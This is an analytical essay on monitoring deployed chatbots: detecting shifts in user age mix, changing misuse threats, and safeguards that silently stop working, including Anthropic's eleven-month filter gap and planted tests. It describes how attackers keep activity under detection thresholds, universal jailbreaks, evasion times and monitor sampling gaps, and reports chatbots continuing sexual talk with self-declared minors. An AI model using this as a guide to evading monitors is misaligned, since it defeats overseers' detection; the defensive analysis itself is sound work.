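Suppose a company reviews a random sample of 10,000 conversations a day from its general-purpose chatbot, and 2% of them are with under-18s. In every group of users, 0.1% of conversations end in a harmful outcome, such as encouragement of self-harm. An update then raises the rate for under-18s to 0.3% and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

In the whole sample, harmful outcomes rise from 10 a day to 10.4. Among the 200 conversations with under-18s, they rise from 0.2 a day to 0.6. Siegmund's formulas give the detection delays for a false alarm rate of one per ten years.

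| Monitor | Information per day | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 conversations | 0.008 nats | 320 days |
| The 200 conversations with under-18s | 0.26 nats | 21 days |
| 2,000 conversations with under-18s | 2.6 nats | 3 days |

About 128 extra harmful conversations would have occurred in the sample alone before the monitor on the total raised an alarm, compared with about eight before the monitor on the group did. The last row shows the benefit of choosing 2,000 of the company's 10,000 sampled conversations from under-18s. Reviewers would read the same number of conversations overall, but ten times as many from under-18s.

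The company doesn't know in advance which group will change. If it divides its users into 50 groups of this size and still wants one false alarm per ten years overall, the delay for under-18s grows only from 21 days to about 36. Dividing users more finely lengthens the delay much more, because each group then supplies less data. With 1,000 groups of ten conversations a day, a tripling in one of them would take about two years to detect.

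The monitor on the total is also worth keeping. If the rate rose by half in every group, a detector tuned to that rise would need about a week on all conversations, compared with about eleven months for a similar detector on one of the 50 groups. It is therefore better to start with the total and a few large groups that the safety argument treats differently than with every combination of age, country and subject.

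### Measuring the mix

With reliable labels, the mix of users would be one of the easiest things to monitor. If the hobbyists' share of 10,000 daily conversations rose from 10% to 12%, one day of data would provide 21 nats of evidence of the change, assuming the conversations were independent.

Developers can infer some labels from conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses a model to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group. The system removes groups with too few users before analysts see the results. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. A developer whose safety argument assumes that people check the work as it proceeds would want to measure that share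 more than twice a year.

Age is harder to infer. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general conversation topics. When the system is unsure, it applies the safeguards for minors, and adults can remove these safeguards by verifying their age. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, anyone whose estimated age is under 18, or who gives an age from 13 to 17, automatically gets a version for teenagers.

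OpenAI calls the prediction "not perfect" but gives no error rate in those descriptions. The best public figure comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults are stuck with the restrictions for teenagers.

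Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a 2026 test in which testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts moved to the teenagers' version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's model for classifying accounts relies partly on long-term patterns, so it may do better with real teenagers than with test accounts.

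For monitoring, labelling adults as minors can matter more than missing minors. In the chatbot example, missing 12% of under-18s lengthens the detection delay only from 21 days to about 24. If the classifier also labels 3% of adults as minors, the group labelled as minors contains 294 conversations from adults and only 176 from minors, and the delay rises to about 45 days. OpenAI's cautious default makes sense for protecting children, but a monitor would work better with a stricter cut-off that admits fewer adults.

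The predicted share of minors can also change when the users haven't. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, and a new version could reclassify many accounts at once. OpenAI also stops predicting the age of users who have verified it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and 300 adults verify their age. Minors then make up about 11% of the 700 accounts still subject to prediction, up from 8%, although nobody has joined or left. To avoid mistaking these changes for a change in users, a developer could run the old classifier alongside the new one for a while and include verified accounts in the total.

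### Users the developer cannot see

When people share an account, the provider applies one person's age or job to all of them. Once a parent verifies their age with OpenAI, age prediction no longer runs on the account, even if the parent then lends it to a child. A reseller creates the same problem on a larger scale, since hundreds of customers may appear as a single business.

When another company builds a product on the model, such as a tool for accountants or a talking toy, the developer usually sees the requests but not who typed them. The developer can require the other company to report its users' ages, but then it has to trust that company's measurements. The developer receives no data from downloaded copies of a model's weights.

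These gaps limit what a developer can claim. Suppose 30% of conversations come through other companies' products, where the developer can't measure users' ages, and under-18s account for 2% of the rest. The overall share from under-18s could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. If the safety argument depends on that share being at most 5%, the developer can't tell whether the assumption holds, however precisely it has measured its own customers. It could get evidence from the other companies, or limit the argument to users it can see and justify the other products separately.

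### Under-age users of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of characters created by other users. It used to admit teenagers from the age of 13, which assumed they could use it safely. Any special protection for them depended on their giving their real age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, also describes weak enforcement of the age limits.

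There were many signs of a young user base. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report on Colorado's privacy law, examined Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI and found that platforms could recognise minors from ages stated at sign-up and age-related data in network traffic. Young people were also sharing their Character.AI characters on TikTok. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analysed character descriptions on Character.AI. Among descriptions that gave an age, 21% of those for popular characters and 28% of those in a more general set included a character aged 13 to 17. The study treats this pattern as support for other evidence that many users were young, though a character's age need not match its user's.

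What users said in conversation provided a more direct signal, but chatbots did not always act on it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one user recalled saying they were underage and getting more sexual language in reply. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a test by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in which a Character.AI bot kept flirting with an adult reporter who had told it she was a child.

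Character.AI tightened minors' access in stages over thirteen months. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced changes to block minors' sexual chats in October 2024, on the day the family of a boy who had died by suicide sued it. On October 29, 2025, it announced a two-hour daily limit for under-18s, followed by an end to their open-ended chats. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives November 25 as the date the ban took effect. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that day that only American accounts were subject to the new age checks.

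A faster change detector would probably have made little difference. The company already knew it had teenage users, because it allowed them to use the product. If the lawsuits are right, the false assumption was that the product was safe for them, and it may have been false from the start. The company could have tested that assumption by comparing harmful outcomes among declared minors with an outside standard, as vaccine monitors do.

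The ban replaced that assumption with a different one, that few users are under 18, but also made users' ages harder to measure. Teenagers who previously had little reason to lie about their age now had to lie to keep chatting, so a fall in declared minors could mean that they had left or had opened new accounts as adults. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that before the ban the company estimated ages from the type of character a user chose. This method is harder for teenagers to get around than a birth-date form, though they can learn to avoid characters that suggest they are minors.

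The restriction could also end. After the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general objected that its limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A safety argument that relies on such a restriction should be reviewed when the owner changes.

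### The privacy objection

Monitoring users by group requires a company to label people by age, health or profession, and often to keep the conversations that support the labels. People tell chatbots about their relationships and mental health, and they cannot control what happens to the records. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories* that officials warned the proposed sale would include explicit conversations with children. In December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction and that user data, except under-18s' data, would move with the platform.

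Few users have knowingly agreed to such uses. In the survey behind *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), more than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them. Checks can also drive people away. One participant in the study of companion chatbots stopped using a platform when it asked to verify their face. If privacy-conscious adults leave for this reason, monitoring the mix of users will change that mix.

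In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI conceded that age checks are "a privacy compromise for adults", but it considers the compromise worthwhile. To limit the intrusion, it uses an outside company, Persona, which deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

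A more general approach is to keep only aggregate counts. A group monitor needs just two numbers a day, the conversations reviewed and the harmful outcomes among them, so software can classify each conversation and discard the text. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed personal details before the researchers received the data. The researchers analysed files containing only classifier outputs and other metrics, and published only averages or totals covering more than 200 users. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) went further by asking volunteers to upload their own chat histories to a tool and send back only the resulting labels. This gives participants more control, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people seeking to cause harm are unlikely to take part.

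Removing names protects people less than it seems to, because the text a classifier uses to estimate someone's age can also reveal much else about them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) studied what AI systems can infer from donated ChatGPT histories with personal identifiers removed. The researchers withheld their analysis of predicting Indian participants' caste because they considered it too sensitive.

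Sampling reduces the number of conversations to review but slows detection. If the chatbot company reviewed only 20 of the 200 daily conversations with under-18s, the delay would rise from 21 days to about four months. Taking more of the sample from under-18s would make detection faster again, but the company would then be examining children's conversations more closely than anyone else's.

On-demand audits are a compromise between keeping all the text and keeping only counts. The company stores the text for a limited period, and staff may read it only after an alarm and only for the group concerned. The storage period has to be longer than the detection delay. With 50 groups and a delay of 36 days, a company that deletes text after 30 days would usually have lost the first harmful conversations before the alarm. Keeping the text for 60 days would usually preserve them and give investigators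 some time to read them.

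## Can a change in the threat be detected?

Serious incidents are rare, so a developer that waits for them to become more frequent will usually detect a change in the threat years too late. Attempted misuse is common enough to monitor, but the developer can count only the attempts it catches, and attackers can adapt to the monitoring. Many important changes become known through a single piece of news, such as a published technique, and a developer can act on that news without statistics.

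### What a threat model assumes

A threat model describes who might cause harm with or through a system. It covers the actors, such as lone individuals, criminal groups or states, and their assumed skill, money and patience. It also includes the routes they might take and an estimate of what they could do without the system.

The biology assistant's release board assumed that attackers would be a few people with $50,000 and no access to equally good help elsewhere. Each part of that assumption can fail separately. A group with little money but two years to spare might do for itself what the hired testers did for $200,000. If another company releases an equally capable model without a filter, the group may not need the assistant at all.

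A threat model can also leave out people who turn out to matter. Anthropic built its biological classifier mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research, all involving working scientists. In two of them, researchers studied or redesigned toxins, mostly with stated medical aims, and the classifier let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in such work, and that only users in trusted-access programmes should get the strongest biological capabilities.

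### Counting serious incidents

Suppose the company expects one serious incident a year and wants to know if the rate doubles. A CUSUM that scores incidents the way the Shipman test scored deaths gains, after a doubling, an average of

2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 nats a year.

If the company accepts one false alarm in 20 years, the threshold is 2.0 nats and the average delay is about three and a half years. About seven serious incidents will have occurred by then. This detector raises an alarm after three incidents within a month or four within nine months. Accepting a false alarm every five years would still leave an average delay of about 19 months.

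For a disaster expected once a decade, the same arithmetic applies with decades in place of years, so detecting a doubling of the rate would take 35 years, with a false alarm every 200 years. Only a very large change can be detected quickly. If incidents rose from one a year to ten, the alarm would come after four or five months, by which time there would have been about four incidents.

A record of zero incidents is weak evidence too. The calculation used earlier for the car fleet, the "rule of three", shows that T years without an incident rule out only rates above about 3/T a year, with 95% confidence. Two years without an incident are therefore compatible with a true rate of 1.5 incidents a year. Ruling out a rate above one a decade would take 30 years without an incident, and the rate would have to stay constant throughout.

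The rule also assumes that the company hears about every incident. If it can trace only one in five back to its product, two years with no known incidents are compatible with a rate of 7.5 a year. The record is even weaker evidence about recent changes. If the rate had doubled a month ago, from one incident a year to two, there would still be an 85% chance of no incidents in that month.

If five similar companies, each expecting one incident a year, shared their records, they could detect a doubling of the incident rate across all of them in about 16 months, with the same rate of false alarms. Sharing also suits the way attackers work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models.

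### Attempts and near misses

Attempted misuse is much more common than serious harm. If investigators confirm one serious attempt a week, a CUSUM can detect a doubling of that rate in about three months, again with one false alarm in 20 years. But the company then has to assume that attempts rise and fall with the danger.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

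If half the accounts came from each period, that rise amounts to about 45 nats of evidence, far more than any threshold used so far. Something had clearly changed, but it could have been the attackers, Anthropic's ability to find the dangerous ones, or how much its newer models contributed to an attack. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have played a part. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample is not random. However, they found more attackers using AI inside networks they had already entered and fewer using it to develop tools beforehand, which supports a real change in the threat. Applying the first period's detection methods to the second period's data would help separate these explanations.

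Whether a monitor detects a change also depends on the proxy it tracks. The median attacker used the model for 16 different techniques in both halves of the year, so a monitor on the number of techniques would not have raised an alarm while the risk scores rose. Technical skill, which many threat models use to rank attackers, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score.

Counts of attempts also over-represent careless attackers. Anthropic observes that people who openly state malicious intent are often not very sophisticated. A rise in attempts may therefore come from amateurs who pose little danger, while a capable group adds almost nothing to the count.

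A fall in observed attempts can be misleading too. One reseller in Anthropic's report served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused sensitive biology requests, the reseller sent them to other companies' models. Anthropic would have seen fewer such requests even if the researchers were making as many as before.

### Attackers who adapt

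Monitoring doesn't affect how the mix of users drifts, but attackers may guess that the developer is monitoring them and do less each day to keep their activity close to the baseline. This reduces the information available to every detector, however well designed.

The information a detector gets each day grows roughly with the square of a small rise in activity, so an attacker who halves their daily activity gives the detector about a quarter as much information. Detection then takes up to four times as long, and the attacker can do more in total before the alarm.

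The table shows this for the biology assistant, which has ten flagged conversations a day. The figures use Siegmund's formulas with a false-alarm rate of one per ten years, and each row assumes a CUSUM tuned to the rise in that row.

| Extra flagged conversations per day | Information per day | Detection delay | Extra conversations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.87 nats | 2.2 days | 22 |
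| 5 | 1.08 nats | 6.6 days | 33 |
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 29 days | 58 |
| 1 | 0.05 nats | 86 days | 86 |

The company doesn't know which row an attacker will choose. The minimax approach minimises the longest delay an attacker could cause. In this example, the company finds the smallest rise that would still matter, tunes the detector to it, and plans around the resulting delay. Larger rises will trigger the alarm sooner.

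If one extra flagged conversation a day matters, the company has to plan for an 86-day delay in detecting it. A detector built for that increase would catch a sudden doubling in five to six days, compared with 2.2 days for one built to catch a doubling. But the detector built for a doubling would take about 20 months to notice one extra conversation a day. If an attacker can choose the size of the increase, it is worth taking about three days longer to catch a doubling in order to catch the small increase much sooner.

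The safety argument should determine the smallest rise that matters. The biology assistant's argument allows up to 15 flagged conversations a day, so the company can tune its detector to a rise of five and expect an alarm within about a week. But an attacker who keeps the daily total below 15 can continue indefinitely without violating the argument's assumption. The limit is therefore acceptable only if the deployment would be safe with nearly five extra attempts every day, all from the most capable attacker in the threat model. For biological weapons, that level of safety seems hard to justify from a count alone.

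In the worst case, harmful activity looks exactly like legitimate work in the data the company collects. No detector can then tell them apart, and the company needs other evidence, such as a verified laboratory affiliation.

Attackers also respond to enforcement. After Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. A drop in activity after a ban is therefore poor evidence that the threat has gone and a poor reason to reset a baseline.

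### What developers' threat reports reveal

In Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the clearest change in actors is that more kinds of attacker can run a largely automated cyberattack. In November 2025, Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored group doing this. By September 2026, it had found attackers of every class it investigated working this way, including lone individuals. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14.

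Anthropic describes uplift, the difference AI makes to an attacker, in terms of speed, scale and depth. In the cyber cases, it judged that individuals were doing work that had recently required teams. It judged that uplift was limited for a researcher planning bird flu experiments, because safeguards had confined that person to Anthropic's weaker models. Investigators made these judgements with no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

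The cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. But a single well-documented case can disprove an assumption that a certain kind of person is unable to do something. If a safety argument assumed that only states could run such attacks, it would need revising after the activist's case, however rare such people are.

Google's analysts reported a similar trend. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) described criminals and states using AI to automate and scale their attacks. In November, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described attackers moving from basic prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. This agreement is useful, but AI companies share intelligence with one another, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

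A count of blocked requests would have missed many of these cases. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its report through its own detection systems or investigations, one through a tip from outside researchers and one through a tip from OpenAI. It discovered the reseller after the biological classifier blocked a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

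Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI systematically reports the time from first activity to detection, but some cases include enough dates to estimate or bound it. Two of these cases involve distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the dates of a campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* gives the date of the earliest activity OpenAI observed in another campaign.

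| Operation | Earliest dated activity | Disruption or disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | Mid-2025 | Disrupted in December 2025 or later | At least 4 months |
| Software for a military drone swarm | Mid-May 2026 | Disrupted by the end of August 2026 | At most 3.5 months |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | April 22, 2026 | Disclosed in late June 2026 | About 9 weeks |
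| Distillation of OpenAI's models | First week of July 2026 | Disclosed on September 30, 2026 | About 12 weeks |

The companies may have detected the two distillation campaigns well before disclosing them. On the other hand, the table omits operations that nobody has found, so the typical gap may be longer than these cases suggest. Some activity is older than the recent disclosures. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the three American agencies traced the earliest campaign, by DeepSeek, to at least late 2024.

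Weeks or months are a long time compared with the length of the attacks. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when a threat began. OpenAI banned two groups of accounts, probably based in China, that had produced posts about data centres and American tariffs. OpenAI does not say when either group began using ChatGPT. It traced related fake accounts on X to late 2025, but those accounts did not appear to have posted text from its models. Most of the posts it identified got little or no response, so the report is better evidence of what the operators wanted than of how much AI helped them.

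A developer may also see only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank with copied academic work and its own index of national sovereignty. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another Russian operation, in which people in Latin America produced much of the published research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. Changes in that part of the operation would not appear in a developer's logs.

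### Changes that arrive as a single fact

Suppose a researcher publishes a technique that cuts the cost of beating the biology assistant's filter from $200,000 to $20,000. Anyone at the company who reads and confirms the result knows that day that a group with $50,000 can now afford to beat the filter. Waiting for attempts to double would take about three months longer, and waiting for serious incidents to double would take years.

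To detect a change in the threat, the company should use event triggers, which are rules written in advance that reopen part of the safety argument when a specified event happens. A change-point detector is the wrong tool because the evidence arrives all at once. The company could count publications about attacks each month, but one important paper can invalidate the argument in a month when the count is normal.

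| Event | Assumption it may break | First question |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a cheaper way past similar filters | Beating the filter costs more than attackers can spend | Does it work on the live product? |
| A new downloadable model matches the assistant on the volunteer trial's tasks | Attackers cannot get equally good help elsewhere | What can they now do without the assistant, or by combining the two? |
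| A supplier discloses a flaw in software the company uses | The filter runs on all traffic | Which routes use that software, and since when? |
| Police uncover a plot with $500,000 behind it | Attackers have at most a few people and $50,000 | Is this one exceptional group or a new kind of attacker? |

The release of public tools for automating cyberattacks is a real example of such an event. Anthropic found that several operations used these tools or versions of them, and that the tools reproduce much of what attackers previously had to build themselves. A threat model that relies on attackers lacking the skill to build such a tool is out of date once one is available. The company can revise the model before the first attacker appears in its own records.

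A new downloadable model can strengthen or weaken a safety argument. If it offers the same help as the biology assistant, the assistant adds less to what an attacker could already do, although the world may be more dangerous overall. But attackers might also use the new model to find ways to get more help from the assistant. The trigger should therefore lead to a new assessment, with no result assumed in advance.

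Distillation makes such events more likely. Anthropic found that a model trained on a frontier model's outputs can gain dangerous abilities even when those outputs contain little about the dangerous subject, while the original model's safeguards do not carry over. A developer should therefore treat a large distillation campaign against any comparable model as a reason to re-examine what attackers can do without its own system.

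Triggers need precise wording. If a trigger is "a significant advance in open models", people can disagree about what is significant, and the company will have a commercial reason to decide that nothing has happened. A trigger such as "a downloadable model reaches the assistant's score on the volunteer trial's tasks" is easier to settle, provided someone is assigned to run the test. Each trigger also needs a deadline and a named person who follows the relevant news.

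Like detectors, triggers can be too sensitive. If 40 events in a year reopen the safety argument and none of them changes it, staff will start to treat the reviews as a formality, and the company should narrow the triggers' wording. Triggers can also miss events, because an attacker who discovers a new technique has good reason to keep it private. The company then has to rely on its counts of attempts, its hired testers, and an expiry date that ends the approval even if neither the counts nor the testers reveal the problem.

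## Can a developer tell when a safeguard has stopped working?

A developer that keeps sending harmless test requests through every route into the model can discover within a day that a safeguard is off. Discovering that attackers can get past a running safeguard takes longer, because people have to keep searching for ways past it. Developers have written about the second problem in detail, but the largest failure disclosed so far was of the first kind, when Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on one route for eleven months.

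### From testers' hours to remaining risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of a safety argument built on safeguards. It describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer cannot argue that the model lacks this ability, so it argues that the safeguards slow attackers down so much that few of them finish.

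The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and daily retraining against newly found jailbreaks.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of an attack. A red team of hired testers then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and plots each tester's fulfilled requests against time spent. Bans would interrupt this work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

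A model then converts time into risk:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average is taken over how long attackers persist before giving up. Safeguards lower the average only by slowing attackers down. Making r requests takes an attacker as long as it would with an unprotected assistant, plus E(r), the time spent evading safeguards for those requests. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist if it had never released the assistant, and the remainder is the uplift.

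After release, the testers continue testing and search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. The developer reruns the risk model with their new results. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

This example of the model uses invented numbers for the biology assistant. Ten people a year start an attempt, and they give up at random, after three months on average. The work takes 12 months without an assistant and six months with an unprotected one, and one in twenty of those who finish it succeeds. People make 300 requests during those six months. If evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, that adds 150 days and brings the total to 11 months.

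| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist that long | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 1.8% | 0.009 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6 months | 13.5% | 0.068 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 11 months | 2.6% | 0.013 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds about 0.0036 successful attacks a year, or one every 280 years. Without them, it would add one every 17 years. If the release board accepts at most one extra attack per century, the argument holds until the evasion time falls from 12 hours per request to about nine. The company can use the evasion time as a safety performance indicator and update it whenever a tester finds a quicker method.

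The estimate is sensitive to some of its inputs.

| Change to one input | Extra attacks per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attempts | 0.007 | 2 times |
| Attackers persist for six months on average | 0.012 | 3.4 times |
| Evasion takes a quarter of a day per request | 0.020 | 5.6 times |
| A universal jailbreak removes the evasion time | 0.059 | 16 times |

A universal jailbreak is an easy method that gets any request answered as if there were no safeguards. Every change except the first breaks the board's limit. Testers can measure the evasion time, but estimates of persistence must rely on expert judgement because very few people have attempted such an attack. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious values but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

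The number of requests is another weak input. Zvi, commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, argues that an attacker may be stuck on one problem that a single conversation could solve. The safeguards would then add only half a day to six months of work, and nearly all the protection in the table would disappear. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm.

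They also simulate the sudden loss of all safeguards to a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, because attackers need time to use it. The developer needs up to a month to respond, so it has about two months to discover the jailbreak. This margin depends on attacks taking months and on the jailbreak attracting no new attackers. If an attacker could cause the harm within days of getting the jailbreak, a one-month response would be too slow.

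The safety case's claim that the safeguards will stay in place is not backed by any measurement. It rests on the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, safeguards did not stay in place even though no outsider removed them.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released models with blocking filters against biological weapons in May 2025. It also uses human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web, which quotes the August report at length, says the filters did not run on any of this traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of those people could hold open-ended conversations.

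The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so requests that the filter would have caught left no record and never reached a reviewer.

Anthropic deliberately exempts some users from these filters, but says it vets them by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how they protect information. Only the vendors that hired the contractors had vetted them. Anthropic concedes in its report that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

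Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could review them afterward. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message the contractors sent and flag harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | Not part of the manual check |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | All |
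| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. Clymer and colleagues assume the same when they count only attempts longer than two weeks, and Zvi's objection applies to both.

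The review is fairly good evidence about the 62 transcripts and weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. It found nothing concerning in a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with up to about 35 concerning transcripts in the whole group. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have been in that group and would have had a ready excuse for asking about weapons. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising harmful content.

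In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low" in a report where it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. In August the company changed February's rating to "low" and concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were more likely to exist. The second correction seems more important, because the review can show that contractors probably did little harm through this gap but provides no evidence about gaps that nobody has found.

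### A filter that never flags anything

A filter that is off and a filter with nothing to catch both produce a count of zero. A dashboard that added up flags from all routes would have shown normal numbers, because the human-feedback traffic had never contributed any flags. A change-point detector would not have raised an alarm either, because the filter had been off on that route from the start.

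Comparing the number of flags with the number expected would have worked much better. Outside Anthropic's own teams, the later review flagged 440 transcripts in eleven months, about 1.3 a day. If a working filter would have flagged the same transcripts, spread evenly, each day without a flag would have added 1.3 nats of evidence that the filter was off. Seven days would have been enough to reach the 8.2 nats needed to limit false alarms to one per ten years.

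This method needs a route with enough suspicious traffic. On a small route where the company expects one flag a month, the same evidence would take eight months to accumulate. The company would also have to guess how many flags to expect before it had any records from the route. It can avoid both problems by supplying the suspicious traffic itself.

### Planted tests

As a planted test of the biology assistant's filter, the company could train the filter to block harmless questions about a made-up pathogen, then send one. If the assistant answers normally, that is direct evidence of a fault, because the filter should have blocked the question.

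One test a day on every route finds a total outage within a day, but the company needs a rule for chance misses. If a working filter catches 99% of tests and there are 20 routes, a test will slip through about every five days. The company can respond to each miss by sending two more tests with different wording. If misses are independent, a working filter would miss all three about once in 137 years across the 20 routes.

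A partial failure takes more tests to detect. Suppose an update lowers the catch rate from 99% to 90%. In a CUSUM built for this change, every miss adds 2.30 nats and every catch subtracts 0.095. After the change, each test adds 0.144 nats on average. Allowing one false alarm in ten years, or 182,500 tests at 50 a day, requires a threshold of roughly 8.7 nats. Five misses within 34 tests would set off the alarm. On average, the alarm comes after about 60 tests, or a little over a day. With only one test a day and the same limit on false alarms, detection would take about a month.

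The same detector would find a filter that skips a tenth of a route's traffic, because a tenth of the tests would also get through. This works only if the tests are spread across models, account types and times of day as real requests are. They should also use the same settings. Tests sent from an ordinary customer's account would have gone through Anthropic's filters as normal while the contractors' requests bypassed them.

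The company should follow each test to the end of the process. A blocked answer shows that the filter works, but the flag must also appear in the log and reach a reviewer. Flags can be lost late in this process. Zvi describes a two-stage system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's AI agents. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two evaluations it also discarded most of the true positives. Testing only the first stage would have made the system look much more sensitive than it was.

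Planted tests are a poor way to check monitors that read only a small sample. rud.is lists the sampling rates in Anthropic's internal monitoring, which range from full coverage of some traffic down to 0.2% and 0.02%. At 0.2%, a working monitor would read about one planted test in 500. Collecting 8.2 nats of evidence that the monitor was off would take about 4,100 tests without a response, or 82 days at 50 tests a day. Inserting tests directly into the sample and checking the sampling step separately would be quicker.

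Tests also need a new baseline when the filter changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier so that it triggers on far fewer harmless biology requests while still generally triggering on harmful ones. Planted tests are harmless, so the improved classifier could let some of them through and look as if it had failed. Before releasing such an update, the company should run its tests on the new version and replace any that no longer trigger it.

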